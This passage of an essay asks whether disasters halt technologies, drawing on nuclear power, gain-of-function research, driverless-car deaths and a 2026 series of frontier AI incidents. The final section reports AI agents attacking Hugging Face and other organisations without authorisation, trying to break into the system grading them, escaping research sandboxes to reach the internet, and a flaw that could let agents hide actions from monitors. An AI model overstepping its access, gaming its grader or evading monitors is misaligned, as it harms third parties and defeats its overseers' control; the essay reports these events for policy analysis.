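The Fukushima accident kept some Japanese reactors idle for more than a decade, but the industry is restarting. On 21 January 2026 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owns the ruined Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor for the first time since the disaster. The reactor, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear power station, had been idle for almost 14 years. According to The Straits Times' *Japan’s TEPCO restarts world’s biggest nuclear plant*, Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, 33 of which could still operate, and this was the 15th to restart.

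TEPCO had spent nearly 1.2 trillion yen, about $7.4 billion, on safety at the station. CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world’s largest nuclear plant* reported that half of the people working at the restarted reactor had never worked in an operating plant. Even a country that wants a technology back can struggle to recover the skills it lost during the shutdown.

Yamaguchi (2026) reported in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* that Japan wanted the plant's electricity partly because of a global oil crisis. She also reported that the plant will run out of room for its used fuel within five years. The accident is therefore only one reason Japanese reactors remain shut.

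In the United States, AI data centres have given companies a reason to reopen reactors that closed because their electricity was too expensive. The government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart three plants, in Michigan, Iowa and Pennsylvania, according to WHYY's *U.S. is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*. The Pennsylvania plant is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. It restarted in 1985, more than six years after the accident at the reactor next to it, and closed in 2019 because it was losing money.

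Microsoft has agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the reactor being restarted at Three Mile Island. Regulators finished their environmental review in September 2026, and the owner, Constellation, expected the 835-megawatt reactor to return in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Eric Epstein, who runs a local safety group, objected that the regulator had let Constellation store new fuel on the site before deciding whether the plant could reopen. "It's a done deal," he told The National in *Nuclear reactor fuel decision pushes Three Mile Island restart forward* (2026), which the regulator denied. Four days before the review came out, World Nuclear News reported that Italy's Senate had approved a return to nuclear power.

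Reactor construction never stopped worldwide, but it moved away from the West. Of the 51 reactors under construction in 2019, Makarin and colleagues counted only three in western and central Europe and two in the United States. By 2025 roughly 60 were being built, about half of them in China. Chinese builders have recently finished reactors in four to six years for about $2 billion each. The two American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024 and together cost more than $30 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion.

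### What carries over to AI

American nuclear power after 1979 is the closest any large industry has come to the kind of halt people imagine for AI. Existing reactors kept running, but no one started building a new one for more than three decades. This history is a challenge to the claim that rich countries never give up a profitable technology.

The easiest explanation is that new reactors had stopped being profitable before the accident. In 2026 AI companies were still planning to spend more every year, as electricity companies were in 1973, so a disaster now would hit an expanding industry. The same disaster could do the industry far more damage if it came after a crash in which investors had already cancelled half the planned data centres. Frightened regulators and a hostile public might then only have to keep investors from coming back, rather than stop projects that were going ahead.

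Nuclear power also had powerful competitors that sold the same product. A country that gave up reactors could burn coal or gas, and coal and gas companies encouraged it to do so. Nobody sells a close substitute for frontier AI. The nearest equivalent to the coal industry may be the workers whose jobs AI threatens, and an accident could help their unions argue against AI, as Chernobyl helped the British miners' unions argue against nuclear power. But people would keep their existing AI tools if development halted, so they might accept a halt more easily than a shortage of electricity.

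Rivalry makes a larger difference. When Italy closed its plants, it did not have to worry that French reactors would let France dominate it. Governments that did fear a rival kept their nuclear programs going. On 7 April 1979, ten days after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Navy launched the *Ohio*, the first of a new class of nuclear-powered submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The Navy went on to build 17 more. The US government kept ordering naval reactors even as it made civilian ones harder to build. Similarly, nuclear powers kept testing weapons underground after fallout had turned the public against tests in the air. A commenter on the 2022 post raised this objection, suggesting that governments might stop the public from buying AI chips while laboratories carried on. Officials who see frontier AI as a weapon would probably keep developing it after a disaster, as the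 US did with nuclear submarines.

Reactors are also easier for local opponents to block than AI training. A company that supplied Long Island needed its plant nearby, which gave Suffolk County a chance to block it. An AI developer can train a model in Texas or Abu Dhabi and sell it in New York. Regulators could delay a reactor by withholding its licence, but they have no such power over AI training in the United States.

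However, a stop in one country could matter more for AI than it did for nuclear power. In 1985 the United States had 90 of the world's 363 reactors, about a quarter, and companies elsewhere could build good reactors without American help. American companies account for a much larger part of frontier AI, and their Chinese competitors still want American chips. If the United States stopped building more capable systems for 30 years, as it did with reactors, China could carry on but might take years longer to reach the same capabilities.

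## What happened to risky virus research after COVID-19?

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter viruses and other pathogens in ways that can make them spread more easily, cause worse illness or infect new hosts. They do it to learn how a virus might evolve and to prepare vaccines, but critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic. Hardly anyone makes money from this work, and no country relies on it for a basic need such as electricity, so a disaster should have been able to stop it much more easily than Three Mile Island could stop nuclear power.

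### Soares's argument

Nate Soares argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) that the failure to stop this research was a bad sign for AI. In early 2021 he had urged effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, to improve government policy on biological risks as a practice run for AI. By October 2022 he had concluded that the practice run had gone badly.

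1. COVID-19 killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Some people suspected that it came from a laboratory, and anyone could see how much damage an escaped virus might do.
2. A ban on gain-of-function research should have been easy. Governments paid for much of the work, and the main force behind it was "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful".
3. Despite this, campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". The US government was still funding the research, and a global ban was nowhere in sight.
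4. AI has enormous economic forces behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is much more abstract.
5. Governments that fail at the easier task after a warning will probably fail at the harder one too.

Soares considered the reply that effective altruists were new to pandemic policy and would have more influence once they were senior officials. He had some sympathy for it but asked why sensible advisers would be so much more influential in 2041 than in 2021.

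His argument needs both the second and third steps to be true, and the history of the research casts some doubt on each.

### Two pauses before the pandemic

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The experiments caused an outcry, and 39 flu researchers promised in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year while governments wrote rules.

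The next pause followed several accidents at American government laboratories in the summer of 2014. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have come into contact with live anthrax, and a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington. Nobody fell ill. In October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause affected 21 projects, but officials later let ten continue.

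The first Trump administration ended the pause in December 2017 and had a panel review risky proposals instead. By early 2019 the panel had approved new bird flu experiments in Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories.

The 2014 accidents had an obvious cause and happened in government-run laboratories, so they led to a funding pause within months, even though they harmed nobody and did not involve gain-of-function experiments. COVID-19 had led to no comparable response by the time Soares wrote. But the 2014 pause ended the way pauses usually do, with new rules and the same scientists resuming their work.

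### What governments did after COVID-19

Soares's third step was close to the truth in October 2022. A commenter on his post noted that a 2021 Senate bill had stalled. The bill would have made the earlier funding pause permanent and might also have denied federal money to any institution that did the research.

Federal and state governments then began adding restrictions. In December 2022 Congress barred the health department from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens in countries such as China. In 2023 Florida banned research that enhances such pathogens, regardless of who funded it. In May 2024 the Biden administration published broader national rules, which still let the government fund risky experiments after a review.

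Those rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and told officials to replace the rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, announced in *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would terminate or suspend such projects. It suspended dozens that summer, including some on tuberculosis.

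The order gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy, but they took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results and could do serious harm to society. These include making an agent easier to spread, making it resistant to vaccines and recreating an extinct one. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH director called this the first explicit prohibition.

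However, a good deal of research falls outside the ban.

| Research | Position under the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Federally funded and "dangerous" | Banned |
| Federally funded and "potentially" dangerous | Allowed if a review body decides it does not meet the definition of dangerous |
| Privately funded, at an institution that also takes federal money | Allowed, but the institution must report it every year |
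| Privately funded, at any other institution | Allowed, though it may cost the institution federal money later |
| Design of new agents on a computer only | Allowed, unless it involves a country or organisation on an official list |

The policy's drafters acknowledged that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. They also allowed a faster review, completed within 30 days, for potentially dangerous work critical to national security or to the response to a declared emergency.

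Officials had still not fully carried out the policy in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promised guidance within 120 days, by 17 November. A week after that date, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, included no such guidance, and the suspended projects remained on hold. The suspension will end once the guidance and the review body exist. The potentially dangerous projects can then apply to continue, so finishing the policy will allow some of the research to restart.

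Other governments have mostly tightened supervision. A Chinese law in force since April 2021 requires approval or registration for riskier biotechnology research. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but it does not ban gain-of-function research. The American policy "encourages global cessation", but this encouragement is not binding on anyone outside the United States.

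These measures weaken Soares's case. The US government has stopped funding at least some of the research he complained about, which is more than "approximately nothing". But he was asking whether the world could agree on a ban, and it is still far from doing so. The American restrictions rest largely on an executive order, so a later president could remove them without a vote in Congress.

His complaint that governments were also failing to pay for pandemic protection has held up better. Congress dropped about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from Biden's main spending plan. In August 2025 the Trump administration, while restricting gain-of-function research, cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that had been ready within a year of COVID-19's appearance. In November 2026 an international panel blamed neglect for the spread of mpox, according to The National's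 *Global health exposed as deadly viruses continue to spread, report finds* (2026). Mpox had caused more than 14,000 confirmed cases in nine months, and a vaccination campaign in Africa had fallen far short of its target of 6.4 million people.

### More defenders than Soares thought

Soares also underestimated how many people would defend the research. The American Society for Microbiology objected to the 2026 policy because its broad categories could stop work the country needs for future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should fund safer facilities and training instead. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported similar worries among biosafety experts.

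These scientists have little money compared with AI companies, but governments rely on them for advice about which experiments are dangerous. That advice matters because dangerous experiments are hard to distinguish from ordinary ones, many of which also change how a microbe behaves in ways researchers can't always predict. A law firm's guide, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, warned institutions that they would need defensible ways to tell a "substantial risk" of a forbidden result from the mere potential for one. Projects that pose a substantial risk lose their funding, while those with only the potential may keep it.

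Some of the scientists' supporters think the lack of a ban was a success. One commenter on Soares's post argued that a ban would have been a mistake, and that governments deserved credit for not imposing one in a panic. Anyone who agrees will see this history as weak evidence that governments ignore warnings.

The small amount of money involved may also have made a ban harder to pass. Few voters had heard of gain-of-function research before 2020, so politicians had little to gain by restricting it. AI companies can spend far more on lobbying than virologists can, but voters already care about AI, and a politician who challenged the industry would get plenty of attention.

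### COVID-19 or a change of government?

The timing suggests that the 2024 election led to the American ban. Biden was president for four of the first five years after the pandemic began, and his administration kept funding the research, subject to review. Trump suspended the funding less than four months after returning to office, one day before the Biden administration's rules were due to take effect. If he had lost, those rules would probably have taken effect as planned.

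The ban was also part of a much wider cut to research funding. NIH terminated more than 2,500 grants, worth at least $3.2 billion, between March and June 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research*. Judges ordered NIH to reverse some of the cuts.

But Trump's first administration had ended the earlier funding pause in 2017, so a change of president cannot explain why he banned the funding in his second term. COVID-19 is the obvious explanation, and the White House's summary of the 2025 order referred to bat coronavirus research in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors first identified the disease. The pandemic seems to have made many Republicans want a ban, which they were able to impose after the election.

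An AI disaster could have a similarly delayed effect. It might change little under the government in power at the time, then lead to a ban years later, when a party that had taken up the cause won an election. The other party could then lift the ban the next time it won, especially if the two parties also disagreed about what caused the disaster.

### A disaster without an agreed culprit

Nobody has established where COVID-19 came from. By early 2025 the FBI, the CIA and the US Department of Energy thought a laboratory accident was more likely, mostly with low confidence, while several other American agencies favoured natural spread from animals. In June 2025 a scientific group advising the WHO concluded that the available evidence better supported an animal origin. The group could not rule out a laboratory origin because China had not provided the information it requested.

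A year later Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, released declassified COVID-19 files. She alleged that they showed links between US-funded research and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and accused Anthony Fauci, a former senior health official, of lying to Congress. Fauci has repeatedly denied misleading lawmakers. *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026) noted that nobody had independently verified the files and that the intelligence agencies still had no definitive conclusion.

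Several people who replied to Soares thought this uncertainty explained the weak response. Fabian Schimpf pointed out that if officials believed the virus had come from animals, they had no reason to see it as a warning about laboratories. Another commenter, Roko, expected that strong technical evidence of a laboratory origin would lead to significant action. If they are right, COVID-19 is a poor guide to the response to an AI disaster with a clear cause.

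Proof of a leak would not necessarily have discredited gain-of-function research, though, because laboratories also store and study unaltered viruses, and one of those could escape. Supporters of the research could then have called for better locks and ventilation.

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Soares, replied that uncertainty about the virus's origin could not be the whole explanation, because governments had also neglected vaccines, which protect people wherever a virus comes from. He also thought officials needed only a small leap of imagination to get from a virus that might have leaked to one that did, but would need a much larger one to get from the failure of an ordinary AI system to the danger of a superintelligent one. Another commenter, habryka, expected people to find other explanations for an AI accident too, such as a wicked chief executive.

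Bensinger's first answer is convincing about preparedness but not about bans, because a government that neglects vaccines can still act quickly against a laboratory the public blames.

### How much one failure proves

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, thought the best reply to Soares was that COVID-19 is only one case, and that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at an easier one. He suggested that this left some hope, perhaps a 10 per cent chance, that governments would act sensibly on AI.

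A rough calculation shows how much a single failure should matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that governments would respond forcefully to an AI disaster. Suppose also that governments of that kind would still have failed to ban gain-of-function research 60 per cent of the time, while unresponsive governments would have failed 95 per cent of the time. After seeing the failure, the person should lower the estimate to

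(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21,

or 21 per cent. If the dispute over the virus's origin would have stopped even responsive governments 80 per cent of the time, the estimate falls only to 27 per cent. Soares is entitled to treat the failure as evidence, but on numbers like these it should not change anyone's mind very much.

Soares's critics also had examples of governments doing better, apart from the American response to 11 September. In the 1990s many computers stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent years fixing the fault, at a cost of about $100 billion in the United States alone, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and had done so by about 2011. Ten days before Soares published his post, a NASA spacecraft deliberately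 hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

Governments acted on the Y2K bug and the risk of asteroid strikes before anyone had died, but neither problem required them to take away something people wanted to keep. Companies wanted their computers to work in January 2000, and nobody makes money from asteroid strikes. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, recalled research by the philosopher Anders Sandberg, who found that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Sandberg's examples included human cloning and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which manufacturers could replace. By that reasoning, frontier AI would be very hard to ban, because many people want it.

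The limited spread of nuclear weapons is harder to reconcile with Soares's argument. Many countries had reasons to want these weapons, but only nine have them. A commenter called Mau argued that this was a greater achievement than a ban on gain-of-function research would be. The United States and the Soviet Union limited the spread partly by pressuring weaker countries that depended on them for protection, whereas the strongest countries would have to restrain themselves to halt AI development. But Mau thought a few governments might be enough to halt it, because only a few countries make the equipment and chips that advanced AI needs.

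Soares may also have judged the response too early. He wrote less than three years after the WHO declared a pandemic, and American campaigners often expect to work on a major reform for six to ten years. The executive order came five years after the declaration, and the detailed policy came after six. Such delays matter more for AI because the technology changes quickly. In mid-2020 the most capable language model was GPT-3, which struggled with simple arithmetic. A government that took six years to respond to its faults would have ended up regulating a very different technology.

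Soares's defenders replied that managing AI would require better government than any of these problems had. Correcting dates and tracking asteroids were well-understood tasks, while nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. They argued that people who expect governments to manage that should be able to name at least one government that is performing better than any has before.

That is a strong objection to relying on governments to make AI safe, but halting AI development might take less skill. A frightened government can stop a lot of work by defining what it restricts too broadly, as NIH did for a time with tuberculosis research. Getting other countries to stop too would be harder, and six years after the pandemic began, the United States had not even extended its own ban to privately funded laboratories.

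## What have accidents done to AI development so far?

Aircraft, reactors and viruses are only analogies, but AI has had its own accidents. The earlier ones involved self-driving cars. Since July 2026, frontier AI companies have also had a series of accidents.

### Two accidents with driverless cars

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside marked crossings. Uber had also switched off the emergency brake that Volvo had built into the car. The employee behind the wheel, who was supposed to take over if something went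 wrong, was looking at her phone.

Uber stopped all its road tests, and eight days later the governor of Arizona barred it from testing in the state. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, with two employees in every car. In April 2019 Toyota and other investors put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit, valuing it at $7.25 billion. Federal investigators blamed the employee's inattention, Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak supervision. Prosecutors charged the employee but not the company.

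In December 2020, Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, a smaller competitor, and invested $400 million in the combined business. The death was probably only part of the reason, because the unit was losing a lot of money and the pandemic had reduced demand for Uber's ordinary rides. Aurora kept many of the engineers, and in 2025 it began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks.

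Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, had its accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The software then misclassified the collision and the car began to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Most of the blame could have fallen on the human driver, who fled. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not at first shown it the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise disputed this. On 24 October, 22 days after the accident, the department suspended the company's driverless-car permits. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. A year later it admitted giving federal investigators a false report.

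General Motors stopped paying for Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on them. It cited the time and money that expansion would take, and growing competition.

The main competitor was Waymo, which belongs to Google's owner, Alphabet. Nine days after the death in Tempe, Waymo announced a plan to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars, and before the end of 2018 it was selling rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, a few miles from where Herzberg died. California did not suspend Waymo's permits when it suspended Cruise's. In March 2024, five months after the accident in San Francisco, the state let Waymo expand to Los Angeles.

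Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News). In September it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By December it had 15 markets. California's regulator counted a record 1,528,823 Waymo rides in the state in September, but *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the miles carried no passenger. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox have entered the business since Cruise left it.

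Each accident led one company to leave the industry, but the industry still grew. The accidents may have slowed that growth, since Cruise had been planning to expand quickly, but Waymo's growth suggests that customers and most officials blamed the companies and not driverless cars in general.

Waymo also had an argument that frontier developers lack, because its cars can be compared with the human drivers they replace, who kill around 40,000 Americans a year. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and that, by the company's own calculation, they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, its cars had about 180 such crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,020 over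 the same distance. An official who wanted to ban Waymo's cars after a death would have to explain why the human drivers who replaced them would do less harm. Nobody can make a similar calculation for a general-purpose model, because there is no agreed rate at which offices or laboratories would have had the same accidents without it.

The accidents also show how quickly officials can act when a company needs their permission. California could take Cruise's cars off the road in three weeks because it had issued the permits. American officials have not issued OpenAI a permit to train models, so they have none to suspend.

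### Agents that attacked strangers

The attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July was the most serious of the 2026 incidents. It happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later counted about 1,200 agents in the test and found that about 700 had joined the attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to break into the system that graded their work.

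On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. In early September evidence emerged of an incident in Germany involving a different group of OpenAI's agents, according to Fortune (2026). On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Agents also got into government websites in the United States and Australia, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

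There was little doubt about the cause. The companies had records of what their agents did and admitted most of it themselves, so the public did not have to decide whether AI had been involved, as it might after a pandemic. Amodei argued against the usual next step, which was to treat the matter as one company's failure. He thought every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack "had happened to them".

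### What the companies stopped

Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards good results. Anthropic's latest delay affects pretraining, the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text.

| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
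| OpenAI, July | Running its best models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet | Different for each project | Some work restarted under new controls; much of the work on Astra was still on hold in mid-August |
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Resumed |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Went ahead |
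| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| OpenAI, September | Training and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No end date | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |

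Fortune (2026) reported in another article that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of its AI development over safety. It is unclear how much the accident contributed to the pause. OpenAI had also found that Astra, an unreleased model, might be capable of cyberattacks at a level its own rules called "Critical", and those rules committed it to pause at that point. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the accident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face.

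OpenAI's rules said in advance which finding would make the company stop, and it stopped when it made that finding. But companies can easily withdraw written promises. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them, and it withdrew that promise in February 2026, five months before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

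OpenAI wrote that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of that cost will last. The company now has other software watch its most capable models whenever they use tools in training, and it estimated that this takes computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the watched work uses. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI could therefore do only

100 ÷ 120 ≈ 83 per cent

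as much of that work as before. That is a permanent charge on development, and in the long run it could slow the company more than a two-week pause did, though chips get faster and OpenAI keeps buying more of them.

In September, OpenAI stopped training all its most capable models after one model briefly reached the internet. This pause was wider than the earlier ones, although the incident was much smaller. The "normalization of deviance" would predict the opposite, since people who get used to accidents react less each time. OpenAI was probably more nervous because so many people were now watching it.

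OpenAI then did roughly what Boeing did with the 787's battery, except that it also acted as its own regulator. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the internet by finding unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used and moving from one system to another. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found, tightened its limits on internet access and started training again on 1 October.

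The public did not learn until 23 October that training had resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had reported several further weaknesses found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An airline could not have put the 787 back into service without an outside check of the repairs.

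GPT-6.1 Astra is the only cancellation in the table. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision probably cost OpenAI a good deal of revenue, but a company that shelves a release keeps the model and what its researchers learned from building it. Elon Musk expected most restraint to take this form, with research continuing while companies keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

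### Money and governments in the same weeks

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than eight weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It was the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity, and the public version refuses requests for advanced hacking. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began. Anthropic had already finished the model, so it was not necessarily taking advantage of the pause, but OpenAI's customers had a competitor's new model to try while OpenAI's machines were idle.

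These events did not seem to deter investors. Bloomberg reported on 29 September, during the pause, that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That was 64 per cent above its March valuation of $852 billion, even though over the summer its agents had attacked strangers and it had stopped training twice. The largest technology companies also left their spending plans almost unchanged.

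Some people inside the field did ask for a slowdown. By mid-August several leading safety experts had signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei used the phrase in his essay of 12 September, where he said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown him how a large group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

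His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to bring in countries such as China. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

The two governments whose agreement he needed turned him down. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. The talks between Washington and Beijing that began that month did not include a slowdown.

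American officials investigated instead. In early September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. At the end of the month a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed that the agency was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. That inquiry had reportedly begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. Such inquiries can lead to fines and new laws, but companies can keep training models during them.

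On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. No court can enforce the accord. It fits the usual pattern of institutional response well, since every promise is about how to keep building AI.

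### October to December

The accord had at least one practical result. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), which would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI described the arrangement as part of its commitments under the accord.

People disagreed about why OpenAI had signed the agreements. California had just sued the company, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, listed 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to sign. Mowshowitz, the commentator who read Anthropic's prospectus, wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.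 He also thought the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as an employee. Both may be right. No law required the agreements, but a company facing a lawsuit, two federal inquiries and possible new legislation has good reasons to look careful.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and make its behaviour more reliable. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers had already moved from work on making models more capable to work on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued.

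Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would halve its lead. But AI development is also getting faster. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that METR, whose researchers Anthropic had let into the company, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. A company that lost six weeks of a year completely but worked at double speed for the other 46 would still make as much progress as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed.

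One blogger doubts that the delay meant much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. New versions of its Fable and Mythos models came out on 9 November, ten days before its shares went on sale. The blogger accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic mentioned the delay in its October prospectus, and a false statement there could have led to legal action against the company.

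Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, even though the company had just told investors that its next model would be late. Index funds had to buy the shares that same day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise, but the delay did not drive investors away.

Amodei also proposed a law that would make developers test their models for dangerous abilities. It would let a regulator block the training or release of models that became more capable without becoming safer, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to build the next one. Anthropic said it would start by waiting 14 days. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman did not explain the government's role or what would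 happen to a company that broke the limits.

If Congress passed a law like Amodei's, an American regulator would for the first time have clear power to stop a training run, which would matter a great deal after a later disaster. But Amodei does not want a regulator to use that power to halt AI development. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

### How much the pauses prove

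Events in 2026 give some support to the view that a disaster would stop AI development. The companies gave up weeks of work worth a lot of money, though no government required it. OpenAI stopped more of its training for a small incident in September than it had for a large one in July. By December the heads of the two leading American developers were asking for limits on their own companies, which neither had done a year earlier. Break-ins that hurt nobody prompted these responses, so a disaster that killed thousands might prompt far stronger ones.

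The evidence on what happened to AI development itself better supports the case that it would continue. One of OpenAI's training pauses lasted two weeks and the other 11 days. Rivals did not stop when OpenAI did. The companies kept releasing models, and Anthropic developed them faster than the year before. OpenAI called its pauses temporary from the beginning and used them to make its systems safe enough for more training, so the pauses were as much a part of AI development as an interruption to it.

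However, the 2026 incidents are a weak test of what a disaster such as a blackout that killed 3,000 people would do, because no deaths have been reported from them. Amodei thought the Hugging Face attack was easy to dismiss for that reason. Its victims were organisations, and most people would not have noticed it without reading the news. Families have blamed chatbots for relatives' suicides, and companies responded with parental controls and age limits, but those deaths are also a weak test because they came one at a time and their causes were harder to establish.

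The weakness can be put in numbers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the world is the kind that would halt AI after a true disaster. Even a world like that would almost never halt it over a few break-ins, so say that development would have continued 99 per cent of the time. In the other kind of world it would have continued for certain. After watching development continue, the person should lower the estimate to

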